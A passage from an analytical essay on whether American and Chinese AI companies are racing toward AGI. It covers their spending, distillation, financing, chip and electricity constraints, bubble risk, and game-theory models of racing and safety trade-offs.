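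Alibaba's and Tencent's operating results give a better idea of what they spend on models. Alibaba groups its model laboratory with its Qwen apps for consumers and offices. That division had revenue of 4.4 billion yuan in the third quarter and lost 10.5 billion on an adjusted basis, so its costs were about 14.9 billion yuan, or $2.2 billion. Anthropic's operating costs that quarter were about eight times as large. The estimate for Alibaba depends on what it charges the division for computing power, and much of the money goes to running the apps.

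Tencent's operating profit for one quarter would have been 15.2 billion yuan (about $2.3 billion) higher without its new AI products, including its Hy models and WorkBuddy, according to 智东西's *资本开支暴涨528%！腾讯继续加码AI，WorkBuddy登顶国内AI用量第一* (2026). Both companies are giving up substantial profits to build AI products, but neither figure shows how much they would save if they didn't want AGI.

ByteDance is giving up profit too. Its net profit margin fell from 26% in 2023 to about 16.7% in the first half of 2026, according to press reports on which the company did not comment. 邓 and 张 attribute the company's rising AI spending to its belief in AGI. That belief may be part of the reason, but ByteDance also runs Doubao, one of China's most popular chatbots, and sells cloud services and video models. It has also increased the share of its budget spent on Chinese chips, partly to heed Beijing's call,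 according to Feng (2026) in *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom*.

### Why following costs less

A company that follows the leader can save money because it doesn't have to discover everything itself. Suppose the leader tests ten ideas for $100 million each, finds one that works, and then spends $100 million on the final training run, for a total of $1.1 billion. A follower that knows which idea worked might spend $100 million checking it and another $100 million on its own final run. It would get a similar model for less than a fifth of the price.

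The final training run would use 9% of the leader's research compute and 50% of the follower's. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated the real shares by comparing the companies' research budgets with the cost of training the models they released.

| | Research compute in a year | Share spent on final training runs | Approximate cost of those runs |
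| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

OpenAI's share is close to the leader's in the example, but neither Chinese company's share is near 50%. MiniMax's is about twice OpenAI's, which fits the idea that it needed less experimentation, but the difference largely disappears when its Hailuo video models are excluded. Z.ai's share is only slightly higher than OpenAI's. Like OpenAI, both companies spent most of their research compute on experiments, generating data and other preparation, though on a much smaller scale, so they didn't simply copy a recipe and run it. Denain and Wu warn that uncertain estimates for three companies aren't enough to establish how much followers save.

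Companies behind the leaders can learn from published methods, rumours and the behaviour of finished models. Sometimes just knowing that something is possible helps, because they can stop spending money on alternatives. Chinese companies also use designs that need less computation, which lowers the cost of each experiment. DeepSeek's V3.2, for example, nearly matched GPT-5 on complex reasoning while probably using far less computation.

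Ideas also travel in the other direction. In 2024, ByteDance published a method called Hyper-Connections, which carries information through a model along several parallel streams instead of one, and DeepSeek later built on it. In October 2025, ByteDance researchers released Ouro, a model that passes information through the same layers repeatedly, so it can do more computation without more parameters. Almost a year later, GPT-6 Astra was reported to use a similar design. If the reports are right, ByteDance, supposedly a follower, was working on an idea that OpenAI, the leader, also found useful.

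The most disputed way to save money is to distil a stronger model, which means training on its answers. Good training data is expensive to make, and a company that collects another model's best answers avoids much of that cost. Zhu, citing industry estimates, said that leading American laboratories may train on nearly 200 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, at least half of them generated by AI. Producing 100 trillion usable tokens might require generating about 1,000 trillion. Anthropic has said that MiniMax collected over 13 million exchanges with Claude, more than DeepSeek or Moonshot did.

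Zhang Yiming told ByteDance's Seed team in July that it would not rely on distillation, according to TechNode's *Zhang Yiming Says ByteDance’s Seed Team Won’t Rely on AI Distillation* (2026). Zhu explained why in December: adding trillions of distilled tokens improves a model quickly, but the team can no longer tell how good its own earlier training was, and it doesn't learn how to make such data itself. Zhu also expects models' written reasoning to become harder to read, which would make it less useful to copy.

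ByteDance's promise not to distill other companies' models is some of the better evidence that a Chinese company wants to lead. Distillation can get a company close to the frontier within months, but it teaches the company little about how to improve its models once it has no stronger one to copy. ByteDance is accepting weaker models now in the hope of better ones later. It may have other reasons, since American companies have complained publicly about distillation and ByteDance earns more than 30% of its revenue abroad. Outsiders also can't easily check whether it is keeping its promise.

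### Racing from behind, or content to be second

Low spending alone doesn't show that a company lacks interest in AGI. A company with little money and few chips may still be racing, even if it follows the leaders for now. It makes sense for such a company to let richer ones pay for failed experiments and save its own resources to try to overtake them later. It might also hope that the leaders will run out of ideas or money first.

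Other companies can do well without leading. A model several months old is good enough for most office work, and a company that already has hundreds of millions of users may earn more by offering them such a model than by building the best one. Tencent seems comfortable with this. Lau told investors that limits on advanced chips might delay its next model, but that Chinese chips could fully support inference. Tencent plans to offer its assistant to all 1.4 billion WeChat users with a specialised model that is cheap to run. A delay to its next frontier model would hinder that plan but not ruin it.

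As it catches up, a follower that wants to lead would have to experiment more, because it would have fewer discoveries to copy, while one content to be second could wait for the next American release. ByteDance is reportedly already training a model with up to 10 trillion parameters, and Zhu said its next generation would be significantly larger. That looks more like an attempt to lead than Tencent's plan does.

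ByteDance's schedule still makes it an odd participant in a race to AGI. If AGI arrives in 2027 or 2028, the company will be second at best by its founder's estimate. Its strategy makes more sense if AGI is further away or if coming second would still be very profitable. Zhu describes AGI development as still in its opening stage, which suggests that AGI is further away. A company that expected the first developer of AGI to shut everyone else out within two years would have little reason to give up distillation now for a better position in 2030.

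## How finance, demand, chips and electricity shape the choices

Two companies can want AGI equally and still spend very different amounts on it if one can borrow cheaply, buy the best chips and sell to rich customers while the other can't. American and Chinese companies differ in all these ways. Some of the other differences between them, such as China's cheap models and its interest in factories, may therefore come from their circumstances and be weak evidence of their goals.

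### How American companies pay for the build-out

For years the hyperscalers could pay for data centres out of their own earnings, but in 2026 those earnings began to fall short. Fitzgerald (2026) calculates in *Follow the CAPEX* that the four largest spent over $210 billion on capital expenditure between July and September, 84% more than a year earlier. The table combines those figures with data from 第一财经's *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (2026). Free cash flow is the cash a business brings in minus its capital expenditure.

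| July–September 2026 | Capital expenditure | Free cash flow | Revenue growth in a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | −$33.5 billion | 39% (cloud) |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | −$9.1 billion | 103% (cloud) |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | $18.6 billion | 48% (Azure cloud) |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | −$2.1 billion | 26% (whole company) |

Together, the four companies spent about $26 billion more than their businesses brought in. In May, Epoch AI wrote that capital expenditure took most of the hyperscalers' operating profits. By the autumn, Meta's capital expenditure was 2.7 times its operating profit, or 1.5 times excluding a large legal charge. Amazon's cloud division spent almost three times its operating profit.

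Companies can report healthy profits while their cash runs out, because they spread the cost of equipment over several years. Alphabet spreads the cost of servers over six years, so $12 billion of new servers reduces its annual profit by only $2 billion. Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, reports that the company sold $12.4 billion of shares and $28.7 billion of debt.

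These sums cover AI spending in the broadest sense, and Amazon's includes some spending on warehouses. Frontier research at the five leading developers used only about a fifth of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and spending aimed at AGI was probably smaller still.

Borrowing has grown even faster than capital expenditure. In November 2026 the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, published its first close look at data-centre debt. *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that companies had issued over $680 billion of debt tied to advanced computing by October, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023. This debt made up about 31% of new investment-grade debt (debt with a low risk of default) from non-financial companies. The Bank of England's estimate, reported in Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026),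 is only 8%, but it cover only the hyperscalers' own bonds, worth over $305 billion, and compares them with a wider total.

Companies are borrowing this much while interest rates rise. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) says that government bond yields are near two-decade highs in several rich countries, and that AI's demand for capital may be part of the reason. Central Banking's *ECB and FOMC highlight financial stability risks from AI bubble* (2026) reports that some Federal Reserve officials suggested a half-point increase in December. But an extra percentage point of interest on $680 billion costs $6.8 billion a year, less than 1% of the $720–740 billion that the four hyperscalers plan to spend in 2026. Higher rates alone will hardly stop them, but matter more to a small data-centre developer that has agreed on a fixed rent and still has to borrow to build.

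Such developers do much of the building. Meta, for example, is funding 20% of the expected $41 billion cost of data centres in Louisiana and Texas, and will start paying rent on them in 2028 and 2029. Other investors are supplying the remaining $33 billion or so. Developers can borrow against a lease like this because lenders trust the tenant to pay. Lichtenberg reports that high-yield bond funds, life insurers and private lenders hold the riskier parts of the resulting debt.

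Chip makers also help finance their customers. They guarantee the future value of their chips, which makes lenders more willing to accept the chips as collateral, and they often buy shares in those customers. Nvidia's largest guarantee, of up to $105 billion, covers a data-centre campus in Ohio and pays out if a tenant becomes insolvent or defaults. If a chip maker invests $10 billion in a start-up that spends it all on the chip maker's chips, the chip maker's sales rise by $10 billion before any outside customer has paid for anything.

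The Federal Reserve counts over $3 trillion of purchase contracts, guarantees and leases that haven't started at seven large companies. The European Central Bank (ECB) puts big technology companies' off-balance-sheet commitments above $4 trillion, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'*. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *How to Read an AI Headline*, rebuilt the Federal Reserve's figure from company filings and found that most of it was the companies' own leases and orders, while guarantees for others made up about 4%. The figure is therefore closer to a list of planned purchases than to a hidden debt. But many of the contracts are take-or-pay, which means the buyer must pay even if it has lost its own customers.

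### Why compute can't grow fourfold every year

The computing power of OpenAI and Anthropic has been growing about fourfold a year. Epoch AI argues that this growth can't last unless AI transforms the economy.

If a stock of chips grows fourfold each year, the number bought each year has to grow fourfold as well. Going from 1 million to 4 million takes 3 million new chips, and going from 4 million to 16 million takes 12 million. Chips also improve, so each dollar buys more computing power than it did the year before. If $p$ is the yearly improvement in computing power per dollar, spending has to grow by a factor of

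$$\frac{4}{p}$$

Epoch puts the historical improvement at about 30% a year, so $p$ is 1.3 and spending has to grow 3.1-fold. In 2025, newly installed computing power grew 2.7-fold while the hyperscalers' capital expenditure grew 1.7-fold, which suggests that $p$ was closer to 1.6. With that value, spending would have to grow 2.5-fold. Epoch says only that spending would have to more than double. The table starts from Epoch's rough figure of $1 trillion for all AI capital expenditure in 2027.

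| Year | Spending doubles | Spending grows 2.5-fold | Spending grows 3.1-fold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2027 | $1 trillion | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |
| 2028 | $2 trillion | $2.5 trillion | $3.1 trillion |
| 2029 | $4 trillion | $6.3 trillion | $9.5 trillion |
| 2030 | $8 trillion | $16 trillion | $29 trillion |

One trillion dollars is almost 1% of the world's current yearly output. By 2030, AI would take around 15% of that output in the middle column and more than a quarter in the last column.

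OpenAI and Anthropic can delay the problem by taking a larger share of the world's chips. At their recent growth rates, they would use about 80% of them within five years. After that, they could grow only as fast as the world's supply, which already looks likely to miss the required pace. Fitzgerald thinks the four hyperscalers will probably spend $1 trillion in 2027, about 37% more than in 2026. 第一财经 reports an industry expectation of $1.3 trillion, an increase of about 78%, which is still short of doubling.

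Epoch doesn't expect progress to stop abruptly. Even if spending stayed flat, the stock of chips would keep growing for years, and researchers would keep finding better methods. If frontier research budgets grow more slowly around 2029, that wouldn't necessarily mean the companies have lost interest in AGI, because they may have run out of chips to rent from others.

A company that plans for fourfold growth into the 2030s is betting on AGI, because only an economy sped up by AI could pay for it. OpenAI's internal forecast is less extreme. The company expects its data centres to draw "low double-digit" gigawatts of electricity in 2027, up from 1.9 in 2025. If that means 12 gigawatts, its capacity would grow about 2.5-fold a year, somewhat more slowly than the threefold growth of 2024 and 2025. Even that would be extraordinary for an ordinary software company, but Anthropic's sales in 2026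 were also extraordinary by that standard.

### Is it a bubble?

In a bubble, investors pay more for an asset than its future earnings can justify, usually because they expect to sell it for even more. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns that share prices depend on very ambitious expectations for AI companies' earnings, and that circular financing makes underlying demand hard to judge. *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026) reports that the Federal Reserve thinks data-centre investment may soon outpace the telecoms boom of the 1990s. In the Fed's autumn survey of 23 financial firms and other market contacts, 87% named AI as a notable risk to the financial system, up from 50% in May.

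The best evidence of weak returns concerns OpenAI's GPT-5, which was the company's leading model for four months in 2025. Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) estimate in *Can AI companies become profitable?* that OpenAI took in about $6 billion in that time, spent about $4 billion running its models, and spent most of the rest on staff, marketing and offices. OpenAI had also spent around $5 billion on research and development in the four months before the release. GPT-5 and the products sold alongside it therefore didn't earn back their development costs before a new model arrived. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken GPT-5's base model within three months.

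A company can have reason to hurry even if it doesn't believe in AGI. If its model has only a few months to earn back billions of dollars, the company has to move quickly, and even more quickly when a rival releases something better.

The evidence against a bubble has become stronger since then. Payments from customers covered nearly all of Anthropic's costs in the first nine months of 2026. Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's cloud businesses together earned about $110 billion in the third quarter, roughly 56% more than a year before. Capital expenditure grew faster, but there is clearly demand for cloud services. Epoch reported in May that chip rental prices had risen by about 30% during the year, whereas a glut would have lowered them. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told analysts in October that "we still have demand that exceeds supply" (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are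 a crucial report card*).

Signed contracts are weaker evidence of demand than they look. Microsoft's business customers have promised it $677 billion in future payments, 73% more than a year earlier, and other cloud companies have similar backlogs. But part of the industry's backlog comes from AI developers. Anthropic has signed $895 billion of commitments, which some of its suppliers will count as future sales. If Anthropic loses its customers, much of its suppliers' apparent demand will disappear too.

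Demand is strong today, but there is doubt about the capacity that companies have ordered for 2028 and later. According to 中财网's *美联储刚示警、欧央行又补刀* (2026), the ECB says credit-driven investment could produce too much capacity and heavy losses for lenders even if AI reshapes the world economy.

A bubble would weaken the view that customer demand explains the spending, but it wouldn't show that AGI explains it, because investors can also be wrong about ordinary products such as chatbots. The two motives can also be hard to separate. Some people at AI companies expect AI to do nearly all paid work better than humans, and an investor who agrees would see AGI as an enormous market. Amazon and Alphabet give their shareholders more ordinary reasons. Fitzgerald, who tracks mentions of superintelligence, found none from either company that quarter. Amazon justified its plans by predicting that its cloud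 division could grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028.

### What a fall in share prices would cut first

Investors have already shown some impatience. Alphabet's shares fell by almost 13% the day after its October results, their worst day ever. In one week of November, companies listed on the Nasdaq lost over $4 trillion in value before prices partly recovered. A longer fall would probably reduce some kinds of spending much sooner than others.

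New data centres that depend on risky loans would be cut first. Lenders were nervous even before the autumn. By the spring, Blackstone, KKR, Apollo and other large private credit firms had limited how much investors could withdraw from some of their funds, according to The New Arab's *IMF warns Middle East war driving financial stability risks*. The International Monetary Fund warned then that a long war in the Middle East could slow AI investment significantly and that companies relying on circular financing would suffer.

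AI developers that pay their costs with investors' money would come next. OpenAI gave its employees about $6 billion of shares in 2025, and if those shares fell in value, it would have to find more cash or risk losing researchers. The hyperscalers could hold out longest, since their advertising, shopping and software businesses bring in cash regardless. They would first stop signing new contracts, because they can't easily get out of the old ones.

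In a slump, frontier research might fall less than construction for a reason unrelated to AGI. Suppose a developer has committed to buying $10 billion of chips next year, and then a third of its customers leave. It still has to pay for the chips, and running experiments on the spare ones costs little more than leaving them switched off, so its research compute could grow during the slump. To learn whether the company was protecting research for the sake of AGI, we would have to look at its new chip orders rather than at how it used the chips it had already committed to buy.

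### Why China's economy favours cheap models

Chinese companies face different conditions, most of which would push even a company devoted to AGI toward cheap models and industrial customers.

China's property slump, which began in 2021, did the most damage to consumer demand. Most Chinese families kept their savings in housing, so falling prices made them feel poorer and spend less. Households that are cutting back are unlikely to pay $20 a month for a chatbot, so Chinese companies offer assistants free and earn money from advertising, shopping or cloud services. These companies therefore gain more from a model that is cheap to run than from one that is slightly more capable. But factory owners facing weak demand will still pay for software that cuts their costs.

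The slump also damaged local governments, which had borrowed heavily and relied on selling land to developers. An indebted city can subsidise a local start-up or install an existing model in its offices, but it can't build a $10 billion training cluster and wait five years for results. CSIS notes that about 80% of the contest for government support in Chinese industry takes place at the local level. Local support also encourages many companies to enter the same business, which drives down profits. Total profits in electric vehicles fell by a third between 2017 and 2024 as the industry grew. A similar price war in AI would leave developers with less of their own money for research.

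Ageing has an effect in the same direction, although less clearly. China's working-age population is shrinking, which makes robots and automated factories attractive, and the country already had over 2 million factory robots in 2024, about five times as many as the United States. Ageing can explain why Beijing wants robots soon, but it doesn't explain why Beijing would be indifferent to AGI, since a country with a shrinking workforce would gain more than most from a machine that could do nearly any job.

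China's thinner venture capital probably matters most to start-ups. Chinese companies struggle to raise money outside the state and rely mostly on share sales and their own funds, according to a short article by ChinaTechNews (2026). Z.ai and MiniMax went public while still small, whereas Anthropic could stay private until it was earning billions of dollars a quarter. A company that lists early has to show public shareholders some revenue, which makes a long and uncertain pursuit of AGI harder.

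Even the largest Chinese companies can raise less money by selling shares than the largest American ones can. CSIS calculates that Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and Xiaomi were together worth $1.22 trillion at the start of 2026, less than Tesla alone. Selling 1% of all four would have raised about $12 billion, compared with about $45 billion for 1% of Nvidia.

Some conditions favour Chinese developers. With property out of favour, savers have put more money into shares, and CSIS counts 114 companies that raised $37 billion by listing in Hong Kong. One fund manager told CNBC that China's last dollar "is going to be spent on AI rather than real estate". The largest companies can also borrow when they want to, as ByteDance did when it obtained a loan of nearly $30 billion.

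### The 23-to-1 figure

Private investors are often said to put 23 times as much money into AI in the United States as in China. ChinaTechNews credits the ratio to BMI, a research firm owned by Fitch, and The Next Web (2026) takes it from Stanford University's annual survey of AI.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* says that private investment figures probably understate China's total AI investment. China's guidance funds, which are government-backed and buy stakes in favoured industries, put an estimated $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. That averages about $7.7 billion a year, although much of it probably came late in the period.

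If Americans privately invested $230 billion in a year and the Chinese invested $10 billion, for example, the ratio would be 23 to 1, but adding $7.7 billion of Chinese state money would reduce it to 13 to 1. Private investment figures also largely leave out what established companies spend from their own profits, which is how Alibaba and Tencent have paid for many of their data centres. The ratio of capital expenditure between the two countries' largest companies is closer to 5 to 1.

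The 23-to-1 figure therefore gives a reasonable idea of how much harder it is to fund an AI start-up in China, but it is a poor measure of China's spending on AI and a worse measure of either country's spending on AGI.

### Too few chips, plenty of electricity

Trade restrictions and limited supply constrain which chips Chinese companies can buy, however much money they have. American export controls keep Nvidia's best chips out of China, and Beijing has limited imports of the H200, which Washington allows. Huawei, the leading Chinese alternative, makes fewer chips than Nvidia and supplies far less computing power, ChinaTechNews reports.

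The shortage affects research more than products. When chips train a large model together, the slow ones delay the rest. Answering a customer's question takes only a few chips, and a company can spread millions of questions across weaker machines. Tencent's shortage of advanced chips, for example, threatens its next model more than its services. A company short of advanced chips will do more of the work its chips handle well, so it will look from outside as if it prefers products to research.

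China has far more electricity to spare than the United States. It generates almost a third of the world's electricity, more than twice the American total. The Next Web reports that China's reserve margin, the generating capacity beyond peak demand, has never fallen below 80%, while decades of underinvestment in the American grid could delay new data centres. Microsoft spent about $5 billion less than it had planned in the third quarter because outside suppliers delivered data-centre capacity late.

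Cheap power can partly make up for inefficient chips. OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts supported about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 1.1 kilowatts each. Running one for a year uses about 9,600 kilowatt-hours, which costs around $770 at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Renting the same computing power for a year at $2 an hour costs over $17,000. If a Chinese chip needed three times the electricity for the same work, the annual power bill would rise by about $1,500, an unwelcome increase but too small to justify giving up.

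China could easily supply that electricity. CSIS estimates that the country's annual generation grew by about 250 terawatt-hours in 2024. That increase could run almost 9 million H100-equivalents, even if each used three times the usual power. This is about four times China's official total of 2.2 million, if officials measure it at 16-bit precision. China lacks the chips to use that much electricity. If Washington and Beijing both relaxed their limits, Chinese companies could probably put new chips to work faster than American companies could, so their response would be unusually informative.

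### The Colossus rental

The clearest case of a company choosing between money and research is SpaceX's decision to rent Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year. xAI, which SpaceX later absorbed, had built the data centres in Memphis, Tennessee, to develop its own frontier models. By the end of 2025 they had the computing power of about 550,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

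Anthropic was desperate for chips. Its annual rate of revenue had risen from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of the year, and it had to serve all those customers. The rent was more than twice what it had spent on compute in the whole of 2025. Epoch thinks it may have paid a large premium, and a rough calculation agrees. If SpaceX added 100,000 H100-equivalents from Colossus 2 to the 280,000 in Colossus 1, the price would be:

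$15 billion ÷ (380,000 chips × 8,760 hours) ≈ $4.50 per chip per hour

Epoch assumed $1.50 to $3 an hour when it estimated the cost of training GPT-4.5. For Anthropic's price to be as low as $3 an hour, SpaceX would have had to include nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents from Colossus 2.

At $4.50 an hour, SpaceX would have given up about $39,000 a year in rent for each chip it left idle or used for its own research. By signing the rental deal, SpaceX showed that it valued $15 billion a year more than anything its own researchers could do with those machines, including any progress toward AGI.

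SpaceX may still have rented out Colossus 1 with the longer term in mind. It kept most of its computing power, and in the spring it planned to expand Colossus 2 to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, five times the size of Colossus 1. Chips lose value quickly as better ones appear, so it may have made sense to rent out the older site while prices were high and spend the money on newer equipment. SpaceX also seems to have needed the cash. The credit rating agency S&P expects a group of six large data-centre owners, including SpaceX, to spend more than their operations bring in during both 2026 and 2027. SpaceX may have wanted to race but been unable to afford to keep all its chips for its own use.

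The deal suggests less about Anthropic, which could have wanted the chips for research or for its waiting customers. SpaceX's decision to rent them out counts against the idea that every American developer puts being first above all else. But if the race is between countries, the rental did no harm to the American side, because it moved chips from a weaker American developer to a stronger one, as a government planner might have ordered.

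### Telling "doesn't want to" from "can't afford to"

Finance, demand, chips and electricity can explain much of the difference between the United States and China. A Chinese company that wanted AGI as much as OpenAI does would still spend less, design its models to run cheaply, sell to factories and leave the most expensive experiments to richer rivals. Most Chinese developers behave roughly this way. But these conditions don't explain why Beijing turned away chips that Washington was willing to sell, or why Chinese local governments scattered the chips they had.

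We can learn what a state or company wants by watching what it does when a resource it lacks becomes easier to get, but we first have to identify that resource. Anthropic still had most of the money it had raised, so we would learn much more from what it did with extra chips than with extra money. Tencent increased its capital expenditure more than sixfold in a year, so it also seems to be short of advanced chips more than cash, while Z.ai is short of both.

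Z.ai has been somewhat less short of money since it listed. In the first half of 2026, it spent more on research and serving customers, and 47% of the increase went to research. About a third of the increase in OpenAI's compute budget in 2025 went to research. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because Z.ai's include salaries and OpenAI was far larger. Still, they give no sign that Z.ai cared less about research than OpenAI did once it had money to spend.

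A sudden supply of advanced chips would be a better test for the large companies. If Tencent and Alibaba used them to build much larger training clusters within a few months, scarcity had been holding them back. If they used nearly all of them to answer WeChat users' questions, they probably hadn't wanted to lead. The supply would also test Beijing, which could let its companies buy as many chips as they liked or keep protecting Huawei. It chose to protect Huawei over the H200, but that was an older chip, and Beijing would give up much more by refusing Nvidia's best.

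For American companies the test works in reverse, because they have had easy access to money for years. If funding becomes scarce, the ones that want AGI for its own sake should cut share buybacks, new products and perhaps some customers before they cut large training runs. SpaceX may reveal its priorities sooner. Anthropic and Google have together agreed to pay it more than $2 billion a month, which it can spend on training its own models, or it can keep renting out computing capacity.

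## Whether rivals speed up because of one another

A rival's progress can speed up a company's work on AGI, while a shortage of money or chips can slow it down even if the company badly wants AGI. Companies trying to build AGI are in a race only if they speed up because of one another. Theorists have worked out when to expect this and what rivals would give up to go faster, which makes it easier to know what to look for in the behaviour of governments and companies.

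### How competition could erode safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability between 0 and $\mu$, then chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability $s$ and causes a disaster otherwise.

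A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and $1-e$ if a rival's AI works. The letter $e$ stands for enmity. When it is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each of the $n$ teams chooses

$$s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

or full safety if that comes to more than 1. Suppose $\mu$ is 1 and enmity is at its maximum. Two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams choose 0.2, and the chance rises to 80%. With two teams and half the enmity, it falls to zero, because neither team minds losing enough to take risks.

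Information raises the chance of disaster. The table gives that chance for two teams with maximum enmity. When $\mu$ is 2, skill counts for twice as much relative to cutting corners.

| What each team knows | $\mu = 1$ | $\mu = 2$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 33% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 42% |

When everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader takes only as much care as it can without losing its lead. At maximum enmity, it chooses a safety level of 0.2 if its lead is 0.2, and full safety if its lead is 1. AI companies can try each other's products and read each other's benchmark scores, so they are probably closest to the case where everyone's capability is known.

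The model predicts that racing companies will cut corners on safety. But it assumes that every team is trying to be first, so it can't be used to show whether companies are racing.

### When racing is the best reply

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND paper, models when a country would choose to speed up. Two countries each choose once between a baseline pace and a faster one that puts less effort into reducing risk. One country or the other is certain to build AGI. The first to build it gets $A$ and the other gets $B$. If only one country races, the other has a chance $x$, less than half, of being first. If either country races, both lose $c$ because of the extra danger.

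For example, let $A$ be 100, $B$ be 20 and $x$ be 25%. If both countries hold back, each has an even chance of being first and expects 60. A country that races alone expects 80 minus $c$, and one that holds back alone expects 40 minus $c$. If both race, each expects 60 minus $c$. The American payoffs are then:

| Danger | American choice | If China holds back | If China races |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
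| Low ($c = 10$) | Hold back | 60 | 30 |
| | Race | 70 | 50 |
| High ($c = 30$) | Hold back | 60 | 10 |
| | Race | 50 | 30 |

When the danger $c$ is below $(0.5-x)(A-B)$, which is 20 here, the United States does better by racing regardless of what China does, and the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. When the danger is higher, the United States should race only if China does. The two countries are then in a coordination game, in which mutual restraint is stable as long as each side expects it.

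Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries have the same information, but adding some doubt is easy. If the danger is high and Washington puts the probability that China is racing at $q$, holding back is worth $60-50q$ to Washington and racing is worth $50-20q$. Racing is therefore worth more when $q$ is above one third.

Now suppose China does not intend to race, but American intelligence agencies put the chance that it will at 50%. At those odds, the United States expects 40 from racing and 35 from holding back, so it races. China sees this and races too. Each country now expects 30 instead of the 60 it would expect if both held back, and the American agencies will think they were right to suspect China.

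With a danger of 60 instead of 30, Washington would need to be more than two-thirds sure that China was racing. Persuading both governments that AGI is dangerous would therefore make an accidental race less likely. The result also depends on a second racer adding no danger. If two racers created a danger of 55 and one created 30, the United States would end up with 5 if it raced against China and 10 if it held back, so it would be better off letting China race alone.

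In a second version of the model, the countries choose a pace and keep to it over many rounds, earning ordinary returns until one of them builds AGI. In the high-danger case, with a 10% chance of AGI in each round, mutual restraint breaks down if racing alone earns just over one point more per round than holding back, a tiny amount next to the 100 points for being first. Ordinary profits could therefore start a race that the hope of AGI alone would not, and fast development has lately been very profitable for Anthropic. A threat to race in reply can help restore restraint, but only if each side can tell what the other is doing.

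### The missile gap

In the late 1950s, American officials overestimated how quickly the Soviet Union was building missiles. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, American intelligence agencies estimated that it might have 500 intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged the fear by boasting about his missile factories, and John F. Kennedy campaigned for president on closing the "missile gap". In September 1961, a new estimate based partly on satellite photographs put the Soviet total at 10 to 25 launchers.

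The United States was well ahead, but it kept building missiles and eventually deployed 1,000 Minutemen. The air force wanted even more and Kennedy had promised a stronger defence, so the false estimate wasn't the only reason for the build-up. The Soviet Union then began a large build-up of its own, and by about 1970 it had more land-based missiles than the United States.

Photographs could correct the estimate of Soviet missiles because launchers are countable. AI is harder to count, as Rendall and colleagues point out, and a satellite picture of a data centre doesn't show whether its chips are training a model or answering questions. A mistaken belief that China is racing to AGI could therefore last longer than the belief in a missile gap did.

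### The case against racing

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, but they argue that this is a reason not to race. A nuclear-armed rival that saw such an advantage coming might attack first. The advantage would also require a very sudden leap in capability, and people would be most likely to lose control of the AI during such a leap. Finally, the few people who controlled the AI could dominate their own country as easily as they could dominate others.

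They illustrate this with payoffs of 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 if both race and 0 for holding back alone. With these numbers, a government should hold back unless it is at least 89% sure that its rival is racing, so even quite unreliable inspections could prevent a race. But this result depends on the large gap between 10 and 2, which is an assumption about how dangerous racing is.

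In another of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. If the two outcomes are equally bad, the United States should go ahead. An agreement that cut the chance of China building it to 5% would reverse the decision. Much therefore depends on whether such an agreement can be verified. They think it can, because a superintelligence project would need enormous, visible data centres, but ordinary AI services need them too.

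Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from the prisoner's dilemma but lower the payoff when both sides race from 2 to 1, because of the added risk of catastrophe, and the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because being first might not bring dominance. Mutual restraint is also worth 3, so racing and holding back are now equally good against a restrained rival. Against a rival that races, racing is still better, with a payoff of 1 rather than 0. On these numbers, even a slight suspicion that the rival will race would favour racing.

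Their case therefore also rests on the claims that racing makes a rival more likely to race and that cooperation has further benefits, such as shared safety research. The first claim is plausible, because a country that races gives its rival more reason to fear it. They also point out that if racing doubles the pace of progress, researchers have only half as long to study each generation of models before a more capable one replaces it. They don't say what a country should do if it is certain that its rival will race regardless.

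Other writers doubt that the race is a prisoner's dilemma. The forum post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* rejects the description outright, and a later RAND paper, Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), finds that risks that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation.

Supporters of racing reply that somebody will build AGI anyway, and that a careful leader is safer than a careless one. The argument works if the careful developer can join without changing how anyone behaves. Suppose a careful developer has a 10% chance of causing a disaster and a careless one has a 30% chance. If the careful one stays out, the risk is 30%. If it joins and wins half the time, the average risk falls to 20%. But if competition makes both hurry, raising their risks to 20% and 40%, the average is 30%, the same as if the careful developer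 had stayed out.

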